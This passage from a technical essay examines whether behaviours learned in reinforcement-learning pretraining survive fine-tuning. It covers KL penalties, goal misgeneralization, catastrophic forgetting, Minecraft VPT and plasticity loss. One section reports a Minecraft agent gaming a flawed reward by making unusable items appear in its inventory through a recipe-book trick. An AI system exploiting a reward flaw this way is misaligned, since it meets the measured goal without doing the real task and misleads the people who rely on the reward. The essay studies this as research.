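where $p_a$ is the action's current probability and $\bar r$ the average reward, here 0.6. The first step is therefore proportional to:

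- $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ for the common good action,
- $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ for the rare good action,
- $0.4 \times (-0.6) = -0.24$ for the worthless one.

The two good actions earn the same reward, but training reinforces the common one five times as much because the agent tries it five times as often. If training continues in small steps until the worthless action's probability falls to 1%, the common action has a probability of about 96% and the rare one about 3%. The rare action has lost more than two-thirds of its probability despite earning the maximum reward every time.

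Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule behind these numbers. Their conclusion that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, whatever the optimiser or KL penalty, is too strong. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards their base values, and at the optimum the ratio is exactly 5 to 1 again. An update that changed each score by $r_a - \bar r$, without multiplying by $p_a$, would also leave the ratio unchanged.

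The penalty's protection is also limited. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. In that case, if the penalty is weak, a policy that is right slightly more often beats one that stays closer to the base model, and training may still settle on a few answers.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simple choice problem that two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, end up choosing only one of several equally good actions when there is no penalty. That action need not be the one that pretraining favoured. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran GRPO on a toy problem with three correct answers. An answer that started out more likely than the others took over, but when all three started out equally likely, the one that took over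 was whichever happened to appear more often in the early samples. A strong preference after fine-tuning is thus weak evidence of a pretrained one, unless repeated runs from the same base policy produce the same preference.

Designers can counteract this. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for favouring some correct answers over others. The penalty raised the share of maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 64 attempts from 68.4% to 73.2%, while the model's success rate on a single attempt stayed at 34%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* keeps the KL penalty but gives good outputs extra reward if they are rare under the base policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 99 \approx 0.46$ would cancel odds of 99 to 1 against an output.

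### When the reward shares the base model's bias

Fine-tuning often uses a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Engineers usually build this model from a pretrained language model, so its rewards may reflect tendencies from pretraining.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pretrained language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any reward training.

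Training pairs of reward models on identical preferences with identical settings separated the effect of the base model from that of the data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training but didn't close. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

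Such a bias enters the formula for the KL optimum twice, through the base policy and through the reward model. If the base policy prefers "love" to "freedom" by 3 to 1, and the reward model scores "love" 0.1 higher for the same reason, then fine-tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds to about 8 to 1. Christian and colleagues measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of assistants trained with those models, so the size of this effect in practice is an open question.

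### Actions the agent never tries

The KL formula describes the best policy, which training still has to find. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no information about the reward for an action until it takes it. If an action has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The agent would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of trying the rare action at least once, however large the reward. If the rare action earned 1 more than the alternative and $\beta$ were 0.05, the optimal policy would choose it 99.8% of the time, but the agent would probably never discover that reward. Real training can make this worse, because reinforcing other actions further lowers the probability of the rare one.

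Cloned policies are especially prone to this. If demonstrators took the short route one time in ten, a set of 20 recordings would contain no example of it 12% of the time, and an exact clone would then never take it. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct an environment where ordinary cloning fails this way at least half the time when there are too few recordings. The cloned policy then can't make up for the omission, however many more attempts it makes.

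Their remedy, posterior behavioural cloning, gives the policy some chance of taking actions that are missing from the recordings. In the simplest case, with $A$ possible actions and equal prior weight on every way of choosing among them, the probability of an action becomes

$$\frac{\text{times recorded in this state} + 1}{\text{all recordings of this state} + A}.$$

With five possible actions, an unrecorded action gets a 4% probability after 20 recordings but only 0.1% after 1,000, because its absence is then much better evidence that the demonstrator avoids it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of a policy that assigns probabilities this way into the ordinary cloned one keeps the same performance guarantee while covering everything the demonstrator might do. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere works less well because it also degrades behaviour in states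 where the right action is well known.

For robot arms, whose movements are continuous, they train a group of networks on resampled versions of the data. Where the networks' predictions differ, they add noise to the recorded actions before cloning them, which produces a wider policy. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this barely changed the success rate before fine-tuning (23.5% against 22.2% for ordinary cloning). The policies then made 2,000 practice attempts, and a separate network learned from these to estimate the value of actions. When the robot drew several actions from its policy and took the one with the highest estimate, the wider policy succeeded 63.4% of the time and the ordinary one 36.3%. On a real arm, after 100 attempts, the wider policy put corn in a pot in 13 of 20 trials and the ordinary one in 5.

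One might suppose that the wider policy helped by collecting more varied experience. Wagenmaker and colleagues checked this on a lifting task by using one policy to collect the experience and another to propose actions at test time:

| Collects experience | Proposes actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 68.1% |
| Ordinary | Wider | 82.7% |
| Wider | Ordinary | 29.4% |
| Wider | Wider | 81.3% |

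The gain came from having more actions to choose from at test time. Having more options matters most for methods like this one, which select among the base policy's proposals without changing its weights. But the wider policy also learned faster on a harder task when fine-tuning did change the weights, reaching 75% success with about half as many samples.

These experiments measured success rates, not values, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that never takes the short route. A wider base policy would give later rewards, including ones nobody has thought through, more control over how careful the robot is.

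### When several goals fit the same reward

A reward can also distinguish two tendencies in principle but not in any training situation. If the engineer fine-tunes the robot only in rooms where the vases stand on the left, turning right and sparing vases earn the same reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level past obstacles and enemies. Their agents earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

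The agent might have been heading for the wall next to where the coin used to be. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so training had produced two different substitutes for the coin within one agent.

The reward had been correct throughout, and the agents could clearly reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make that ability part of their definition, to distinguish an unintended goal from incompetence. In one of their examples, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields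 after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

These agents learned from the task reward from the start, so the experiments show that several goals can fit the same reward, but not that a tendency from task-free pretraining persisted. Pretraining might plausibly decide between those goals, but neither project tested this. Researchers could test it by pretraining one group of agents to run right and another to approach small objects, fine-tuning both on the original CoinRun levels, and then moving the coin. If the two groups went to different places, the difference would come from pretraining.

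Training on situations that separate the goals can resolve the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that such a small share isn't always enough. In two of their three grid-world games, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

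The reason is that ordinary training maximises average return. If the goals come apart in 1% of levels and the best possible return is 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can leave that agent as it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use regret, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in a level $\theta$:

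$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. An agent that ignores the true goal now loses up to 1 instead of 0.01, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where it fails. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum provably also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mixture of the same levels.

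The method helped in practice but didn't always work. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in one corner, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and ordinary training didn't. The most flexible adversary succeeded in all three games, even when only 0.001% of levels distinguished the goals, but it had to be given the best possible return for each level. When it estimated this from the agent's best attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to reveal the best possible return. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that the training process can produce them.

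### When the disposition should give way

The robot's base policy takes the long route 99 times in 100. If we treat the route as a single choice and the penalty is weak, such as $\beta = 0.001$, the optimal policy takes the short route almost every time. In 300 attempts, the base policy has a 95% chance of taking the short route at least once, so fine-tuning has something to reinforce. With enough training, the robot should lose its carefulness in the rooms where it trains.

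Changing any one of these conditions can preserve the pretrained disposition. If $\gamma$ were 1, both routes would earn the same, and no setting of $\beta$ would make the short route more likely than the long one. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the optimal policy would take the short route only 4% of the time. If the base policy took the short route only once in a million attempts, 300 attempts would almost certainly not include it.

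The argument above treats the policy as a table of separate probabilities. In a neural network, an update for one room also changes behaviour in others, so fine-tuning can erase tendencies that the reward never discouraged. Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn, and language models may drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. The formula for the optimum doesn't account for either effect.

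## What happens to pretrained behaviours when agents are fine-tuned?

If pretraining gave an agent only useful abilities, more pretraining should make later tasks easier to learn. Laskin and colleagues tested this in their benchmark by saving copies of each agent at four points in pretraining, from 100,000 to 2 million steps, and fine-tuning each copy for 100,000 steps. The benchmark covers eight ways of rewarding agents during pretraining and twelve later tasks, such as walking, flipping and reaching. Some agents received exact readings of their body's position, while others received only camera images.

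Laskin and colleagues sorted the eight methods into three families, which reward surprise, variety or distinguishable skills, and compared them on three simulated bodies, using either exact position readings or camera images as input. In 9 of the 18 comparisons, later performance stayed flat or got worse with longer pretraining. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. With position readings, a network without pretraining did about as well after 100,000 steps as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more with camera images, so much of its benefit may have come from learning to interpret the images.

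Habits left over from practice could explain the declines, but so could other factors, and the scores alone can't separate them. The agents also kept their critic, the network that estimates future reward, after training it for up to 2 million steps to estimate novelty or some other intrinsic reward. Bad estimates slow learning whatever the agent's habits are. The network might also have lost plasticity, and Laskin and colleagues suspect that their simple method of fine-tuning contributed. Finding a lasting disposition would require looking at the agents' behaviour as well as their scores, for example by checking whether a walker pretrained on novelty wanders off course more than an equally good walker that never practised. Laskin and colleagues also warn that practice without a task may produce policies that don't match human intent.

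Later results make it harder to blame task-free practice itself. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2023), Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues trained agents that learned a world model during practice and planned with it during fine-tuning. The agents reached about 94% of the reference score from camera images, the harder of the two settings.

### How an agent forgets what nobody discouraged

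Fine-tuning a neural network in one situation can erase its behaviour in another, because it uses the same weights in both. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has two weights, $w$ and $b$. The agent must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It observes a single number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability $\sigma(w\,o + b)$.

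If pretraining covers only the walk home, fine-tuning on the way out can erase most of the skill the agent learned, even if the agent never walks home during fine-tuning and gets no reward for behaving differently there. Each training update changes $w$ in proportion to $o$ and $b$ in proportion to 1, so an update on the way out that raises $w\,o+b$ by $1+c^2$ there also raises it by $1-c^2$ on the way home. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and pretraining teaches an agent with zero initial weights to step left 95% of the time on the way home. If fine-tuning then teaches it to step right 95% of the time on the way out, its chance of stepping left on the way home drops to about 53%.

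With $c = 2$ the effect reverses, and learning the way out makes the agent better at returning home. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was indeed worse when $c$ was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent trained for longer before it used the old skill.

The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The arm was pretrained on the last two stages until it always succeeded, then fine-tuned on the whole sequence. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, while it was still learning the early stages, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. It learned the full sequence no faster than a network trained from scratch.

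Changing the order of the stages shows that the arm forgot its old skills because of the delay before it used them. When the familiar stages came first, plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting and did as well as methods designed to prevent it, sometimes slightly better. Even one unfamiliar stage at the start removed most of the benefit of pretraining, and four removed nearly all of it. Stages fairly similar to the familiar ones could also cause forgetting. In another test, the early stages were copies of the familiar ones with a constant added to every observation. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting.

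The evidence is mixed on whether the arm lost the old behaviour or only suppressed it. For the wall-pushing stage, Wołczyk and colleagues tracked how likely the fine-tuned policy was to choose the pretrained policy's actions. After 500,000 steps, this likelihood had collapsed everywhere. It didn't return to its old level when the arm later learned to succeed again, so the arm had found a different solution. But networks with three layers regained the old skills fairly quickly after their performance dropped to zero, which suggests that they retained some trace of those skills. Networks with two or four layers didn't show this advantage, and the researchers found no clear relation between network size and forgetting.

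All this evidence is about skills, but it also bears on dispositions, because an agent that has forgotten how to do something can't tend to do it. If the household robot's owner fine-tuned it for a long time in rooms without vases, it might lose its careful detours and walk straight into the next vase it met, even though nobody had rewarded it for haste around vases.

### Which situations a penalty protects

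In the dungeon game NetHack, the pretrained policy had at least seen the whole task. It was a network cloned from 115 billion recorded steps of AutoAscend, the best rule-based NetHack program. The copy was imperfect and rarely got past the first level of the dungeon, so fine-tuning began with a great deal of experience of that level and almost none of the deeper ones. Wołczyk and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with three ways of holding on to the old policy:

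| Training | What it protects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no fine-tuning | – | 5,218 |
| Reward only, from scratch | Nothing | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 647 |
| Weight penalty | The weights that mattered most to the old policy | 3,976 |
| Replay | Old behaviour in recorded situations | 7,610 |
| Kickstarting | Old behaviour in situations the agent now meets | 10,588 |

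Plain fine-tuning cost the agent almost nine-tenths of its score and left it slightly worse than an agent that had never seen a recording. The best method doubled the starting score. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the researchers switched off a bonus for random actions when they used the protective methods.)

Kickstarting and replay both add a cost for moving away from the pretrained policy $\pi_0$:

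$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

Kickstarting and replay differ only in where the situations $s$ come from. Kickstarting uses situations the agent encounters during fine-tuning, as the usual KL penalty does, while replay uses a stored set. So the usual penalty does little to protect behaviour in situations that fine-tuning never reaches, however large its weight.

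The difference showed in Sokoban, a part of NetHack where the player has to push boxes into place. Solving the puzzle gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps for the rest of the game. Agents lost the skill under plain fine-tuning. Those trained with kickstarting also struggled to keep it, because early in fine-tuning they never got as far as Sokoban. Replay kept training agents on the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues leave the problem of distinguishing behaviours worth keeping from those worth forgetting to future work. None of their methods makes this distinction, and a replay buffer would preserve a bad habit just as well as a useful skill.

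In the robot-arm sequence, kickstarting failed completely because it made the arm imitate the pretrained policy even in the early stages, which that policy had never learned. With replay, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time, and storing only 100 examples kept most of the benefit.

Wołczyk and colleagues' third test comes closest to measuring a general tendency. It used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The researchers pretrained agents from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned them on the whole game. As with the arm, the agents' success in Room 7 fell while they were playing earlier rooms. It began to recover when they reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

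Yet the fine-tuned agents quickly left the first room, which they had never seen in pretraining, while agents trained from scratch spent a long time there. Something about how to explore had carried over. The agents without replay later explored fewer rooms than those with it, so this too seems to have faded. It isn't clear whether the agents were disposed to explore or just better at it. They received a novelty bonus in both phases, and a test for the disposition would have to remove it.

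### Minecraft players as a starting point

Imitating people raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to clone the behaviour of Minecraft players from online videos, which don't show what keys the players pressed. They paid contractors to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements, then used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network with half a billion parameters learned from these labels to predict the players' actions from past frames alone.

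Without being given a task, the resulting model chopped down trees, hunted animals, fought zombies and raided village chests. It also exaggerated a less useful human habit. Human players press nothing 35% of the time, for example while they wait for something to finish, but early versions of the model were often idle more than 95% of the time, until the team deleted idle frames from the training data. Although cloning is supposed to match the frequencies in the data, a model's dispositions can differ from those of the people it copies.

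The team then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a smaller version, with about 248 million parameters, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Skilled players usually take more than twenty. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way. A randomly initialised network got almost no reward in about 1.4 million episodes. The best agent started from a model that the team had trained further on videos of the opening minutes of the game. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal reached these milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

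That result depended on a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while being rewarded for chopping wood. Each condition had only one training run, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate because it did even worse at the standard one. But the pattern fits what the NetHack results suggest.

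The penalty replaced the usual bonus for random actions, so an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another would do what a player in the videos probably would. Baker and colleagues wanted this default because random key presses rarely achieve anything interesting in Minecraft. They started the penalty's weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, reducing it to about 0.027. They intended this schedule to protect skills early on and let the agent depart from human behaviour later if that earned more reward.

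In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues used the captions on some of the videos to train the model to take instructions. It became somewhat steerable, collecting more seeds when told that it was going to collect them. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, as most players would. This looks like a pretrained preference overriding an instruction, but the model may not have learned what the instruction meant, since instructions had no significant effect on what it crafted in general.

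### Was the Minecraft agent reluctant to craft?

The original model rarely made anything, producing 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Reinforcement learning applied directly to this model got it as far as iron ore and furnaces, but it never smelted iron. Fine-tuning may have been unable to overcome a tendency not to craft.

After further imitation training, consisting of two passes over recordings of contractors building houses, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. A strong reluctance to craft should not have disappeared so easily, so the earlier low rate is better described as a weak habit of crafting. A weak habit still leaves reinforcement learning little to reward. Baker and colleagues gave this explanation for the failure to smelt iron, which the original model was very unlikely to do even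 when it had everything it needed.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, adds a different explanation. If a Minecraft player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. The item is unusable, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the original model learned this trick and collected the reward for a crafting table without getting the real one it needed to make a pickaxe. The researchers suspect that this was the main reason fine-tuning from that model failed.

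The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent didn't learn the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But in the 2022 results it mined iron ore and built furnaces, and furnaces need stone, which a player can't mine without a working pickaxe. Perhaps the agent used the trick only for some items or in some runs.

The better agent is more informative. It started from the early-game model and did not adopt the trick, although its reward function had the same flaw. The researchers hypothesise that this model had a stronger tendency to craft properly, because nearly all the videos it had trained on show people doing so. Once an agent can craft reliably, the trick is no longer worthwhile, since real tools lead to much larger rewards later. If they are right, pretraining determined which of two rewarded behaviours the agent settled on. The explanation is plausible but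 untested, and the two starting models also differed in how well they played.

### When the old recordings are gone

Robots and other agents often start with offline reinforcement learning and then continue training in the real environment. Many methods mix the old recordings into the new training, which works like replay in NetHack. But an engineer may have to delete the recordings because of storage, privacy or licensing. The obvious precaution is to keep using the cloning loss that originally tied the policy to the recordings.

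*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that this has the opposite of its intended effect. Without the recordings, the agent can clone only its own recent behaviour, so each round of cloning narrows the policy further. Suppose the household robot's pretrained policy proposes the long route 10% of the time, and the robot draws four proposals and follows the one its critic rates highest. If the critic wrongly rates the short route higher, the robot takes the long one only when all four proposals are for it, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that clones this behaviour will then propose the long route 0.01% of the time. If the critic later learns that the long route is better, that route will be among the four proposals only 0.04% of the time, compared with 34% if the engineer had frozen the original policy.

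Islam and colleagues tested freezing on 35 simulated tasks in which robots had to move objects or find their way through mazes. They pretrained each agent for a million updates, discarded the recordings and fine-tuned for a million steps. For one of their methods, they also varied when the cloning stopped:

| Cloning stops after | Moving two cubes | Ant playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
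| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Varying the weight of the cloning loss from a tenth to ten times its usual value didn't prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 steps of experience with the pretrained policy before fine-tuning prevented it, but freezing still gave better results. The same collapse occurred with recordings of people operating robot arms.

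Freezing works only if the frozen policy can propose a varied enough range of actions. The successful agents used flow policies, which turn random noise into actions and can represent several different ways of acting in the same situation. When Islam and colleagues used a policy that can represent only one typical action with some variation around it, performance collapsed even without further cloning. With a flow policy, agents improved on their starting level even when the recordings were noisy and the recorded behaviour poor, because the critic could select the better proposals. As in Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments with wider cloned policies, a broad pretrained policy allowed the later reward to have more influence on behaviour.

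### Keep the policy or keep the data?

It isn't always wise to protect the pretrained policy. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that engineers should compare the policy's average return with that of the recordings, and stay close to whichever is higher. They tried this on 21 datasets with three kinds of pretraining, which makes 63 settings:

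| Before fine-tuning | Settings | Staying near the policy did better | No clear difference | Reusing the data did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than data | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy worse than data | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and predicted the wrong direction in only 3. It did poorly when policy and data were about equal, though the differences in those settings were mostly small.

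The researchers express the best performance an agent reaches in fine-tuning as the better of its two starting points, minus its worst drop below that level, plus its climb from the lowest point to the highest. An agent that starts at 60 (with recordings that average 40), falls to 30 and then climbs to 90 has lost 30 and gained 60. This is true by definition, but it helps explain why strong protection can backfire. Among the methods that stay near the policy, Li, Ni and colleagues compared continued pessimism with collecting some experience before the first update. Pessimism reduced the early drop but also limited the later climb, and it did better in only 5 of the 32 settings in the first row, where the policy was already close to the best possible.

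In 13 of the 23 settings where the pretrained policy was worse than the data, agents that reset all their weights and relearned from the old recordings plus new experience did better than agents that used the same data but kept their pretrained weights. Pretraining had apparently taught these networks little of use and made them less able to learn. So a pretrained network can make an agent learn less well even if it contains no behaviour that anyone would call a value.

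All these comparisons measure reward. An engineer who followed the rule would keep a policy that scores well but breaks vases, as long as the reward doesn't penalise breakage, and might discard a careful one that scores badly.

### Adapting an agent without changing its weights

An operator can adapt a behavioural foundation model without any forgetting by searching for a better prompt and leaving the network unchanged, as in the one-legged balancing test with BFM-Zero. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that these models usually contain better policies for a task than the one the standard prompt retrieves. Their systematic search among prompts improved performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes and largely avoided the early drop that is common when engineers fine-tune the weights.

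The drawback is that whatever all the prompts have in common, such as a human-like way of moving, stays exactly as pretraining left it. When a tendency persists in this way, we can't tell how firmly pretraining fixed it, because no training has acted against it.

### What decides whether a behaviour survives

Most of the differences between these results come down to whether fine-tuning soon returns to the old situations, whether it rewards the old behaviour there and whether the method protects that behaviour:

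| Case | Old situations come up early? | Old behaviour rewarded? | Protected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, familiar stages first | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Robot arm, familiar stages last | No | Yes, once reached | No | Lost, then replaced by a new solution |
| Same, with replay | No | Yes, once reached | Yes | Largely kept |
| Sokoban in NetHack | No | Not immediately | No | Lost |
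| Minecraft tools, no KL penalty | Rarely | Yes, once made | No | Apparently lost |
| Minecraft tools, with KL penalty | Rarely | Yes, once made | Yes | Kept and extended |
| Cloning after the recordings are gone | Varies | Varies | In intention only | Mostly lost |

Reward alone wasn't enough to keep a behaviour. The robot arm's old skills would have earned reward, but it lost them because it didn't use them soon enough. In these experiments, pretrained behaviour was fragile by default, and where it lasted through a long stretch of unrelated training, researchers had usually taken steps to preserve it. This counts against the view that pretraining bakes in values, but it also suggests that an agent made careful in pretraining may not stay careful when it is fine-tuned on something else.

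No row in the table covers a case where the reward steadily opposed the old behaviour in situations the agent kept meeting. The crafting trick comes closest, but there exploiting the reward flaw increased reward only in the short run. A direct test could use agents that are equally able to take a careful or a careless route and differ only in which they learned to prefer. It would fine-tune half in rooms where carelessness gets slightly more reward, and the other half in rooms where the choice never arises. On the evidence so far, the second group could lose its carefulness too, and a KL penalty that covers only the rooms it visits would not prevent that.

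## Does early training have more lasting effects than later training?

The robot arms and NetHack agents that lost their old skills suggest that an agent's latest training influences it most. But people sometimes generalise from the first facts they learn and pay less attention to later ones, which psychologists call a primacy effect. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterpart in artificial agents, defined as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

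### Too much training on too little data

Nikishin and colleagues' first experiment used a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. A standard agent updates its networks once for every step it takes. The researchers let another agent take 100 steps, updated it 100,000 times on those steps alone and then trained it normally. After almost a million further steps, it still hadn't recovered.

Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but milder versions also do damage. An agent with nine updates per step did badly at the same task. To test whether it had failed for lack of useful experience, Nikishin and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but had become unable to learn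 from it.

Ordinary training also gives early experience more weight. Many agents store their steps and train on random samples from the store. If an agent draws $B$ samples after each step, then by step $T$ it has used the experience from step $i$ about

$$\sum_{t=i}^{T} \frac{B}{t} \approx B \ln\frac{T}{i}$$

times. After a million steps, it has used step 1,000 ten times as often as step 500,000.

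Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to periodically reset the last few layers of the network to random weights (or all the layers, if the network is small) while keeping the stored experience. With each method at its best settings, resets raised typical scores by 26% on Atari games, 31% on simulated robots with position readings and 34% on simulated robots with cameras. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the scores of the robots with position readings. Agents could recover from a reset within a few thousand steps because they still had their old experience to train on. Deleting that experience as well hurt performance a lot.

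A reset removes any preference and any damage in the layers it affects, so the higher scores don't show which of the two had limited the agents' performance. A reset also doesn't correct a bias in the stored experience. If the household robot had only ever taken the long route, it would probably learn that route again.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Researchers now usually discuss these failures as a loss of plasticity, which is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define the loss by comparison with a fresh network. Both networks train on the same new task, and the loss of plasticity is

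$$c(\text{old network after training}) - c(\text{fresh network after training}),$$

where $c$ is the error that remains.

According to Klein and colleagues, recent work has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable causes. The phrase "overfitting to early experience" describes a pattern but doesn't identify which part of the network an engineer should check or repair.

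Inactive units are the easiest cause to measure. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative in every situation, its gradient is also zero, so training cannot directly reactivate it. Growing weights may also be a cause, because they can make training unstable and push units into ranges where they barely respond to their inputs.

A network's features can also collapse. The network summarises each situation as a list of numbers, and if those lists vary in only a few directions, it's hard for the network to treat different situations differently. Researchers count the directions with the effective rank,

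$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th strongest direction, $d$ the number of directions and $\delta$ a small tolerance. With $\delta = 0.05$, four directions with strengths of 25 each have an effective rank of 4, while strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.

Klein and colleagues say it is unclear whether inactive units cause the loss of plasticity or just accompany it, and they say much the same about collapsed features. They also doubt that frequent updates are the root cause, since agents lose plasticity on some Atari games at ordinary update rates.

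There is now a more specific explanation for what happened to the agent that trained 100,000 times on 100 steps. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, and focused on runaway value estimates. According to Klein and colleagues, these arise because the agent overrates actions missing from its data, as in offline reinforcement learning without pessimism. The resulting errors produce large updates, the weights grow, and the estimates rise further. Rescaling the network's features to a fixed length interrupts this cycle, and agents with this change did as well after heavy early training as agents that had no heavy early training. Since they had trained just as heavily on their first few steps as the agents that did poorly, early exposure can't have been enough on its own to cause the poor performance.

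### Unable to change, or inclined not to

Nikishin and colleagues introduce their subject with a guitarist, Bob, who practises a passage for nights with an awkward technique. A friend shows him a better technique, which he is able to use, but in rehearsal he slips back into the first. Bob has a disposition, because he can play the passage either way and tends to play it the way he learned first. The agents in the experiments, by contrast, never learned to run well. They lost a capability, so they fail the second test for "baked in", that the agent can do otherwise.

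Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, provide the clearest evidence that early training can have lasting effects even when a network doesn't retain what it first learned. They trained simple networks to classify pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. Some networks trained first on pictures with random labels, which teach nothing useful, and then mostly on correct labels until they stopped improving. Small networks that began with random labels remained worse at classifying the pictures correctly than small networks that began with correct labels. In large networks the difference almost disappeared. But networks of every size ended up bad at reproducing the random labels, so the small networks' lasting disadvantage does not look like a preference for what they learned first.

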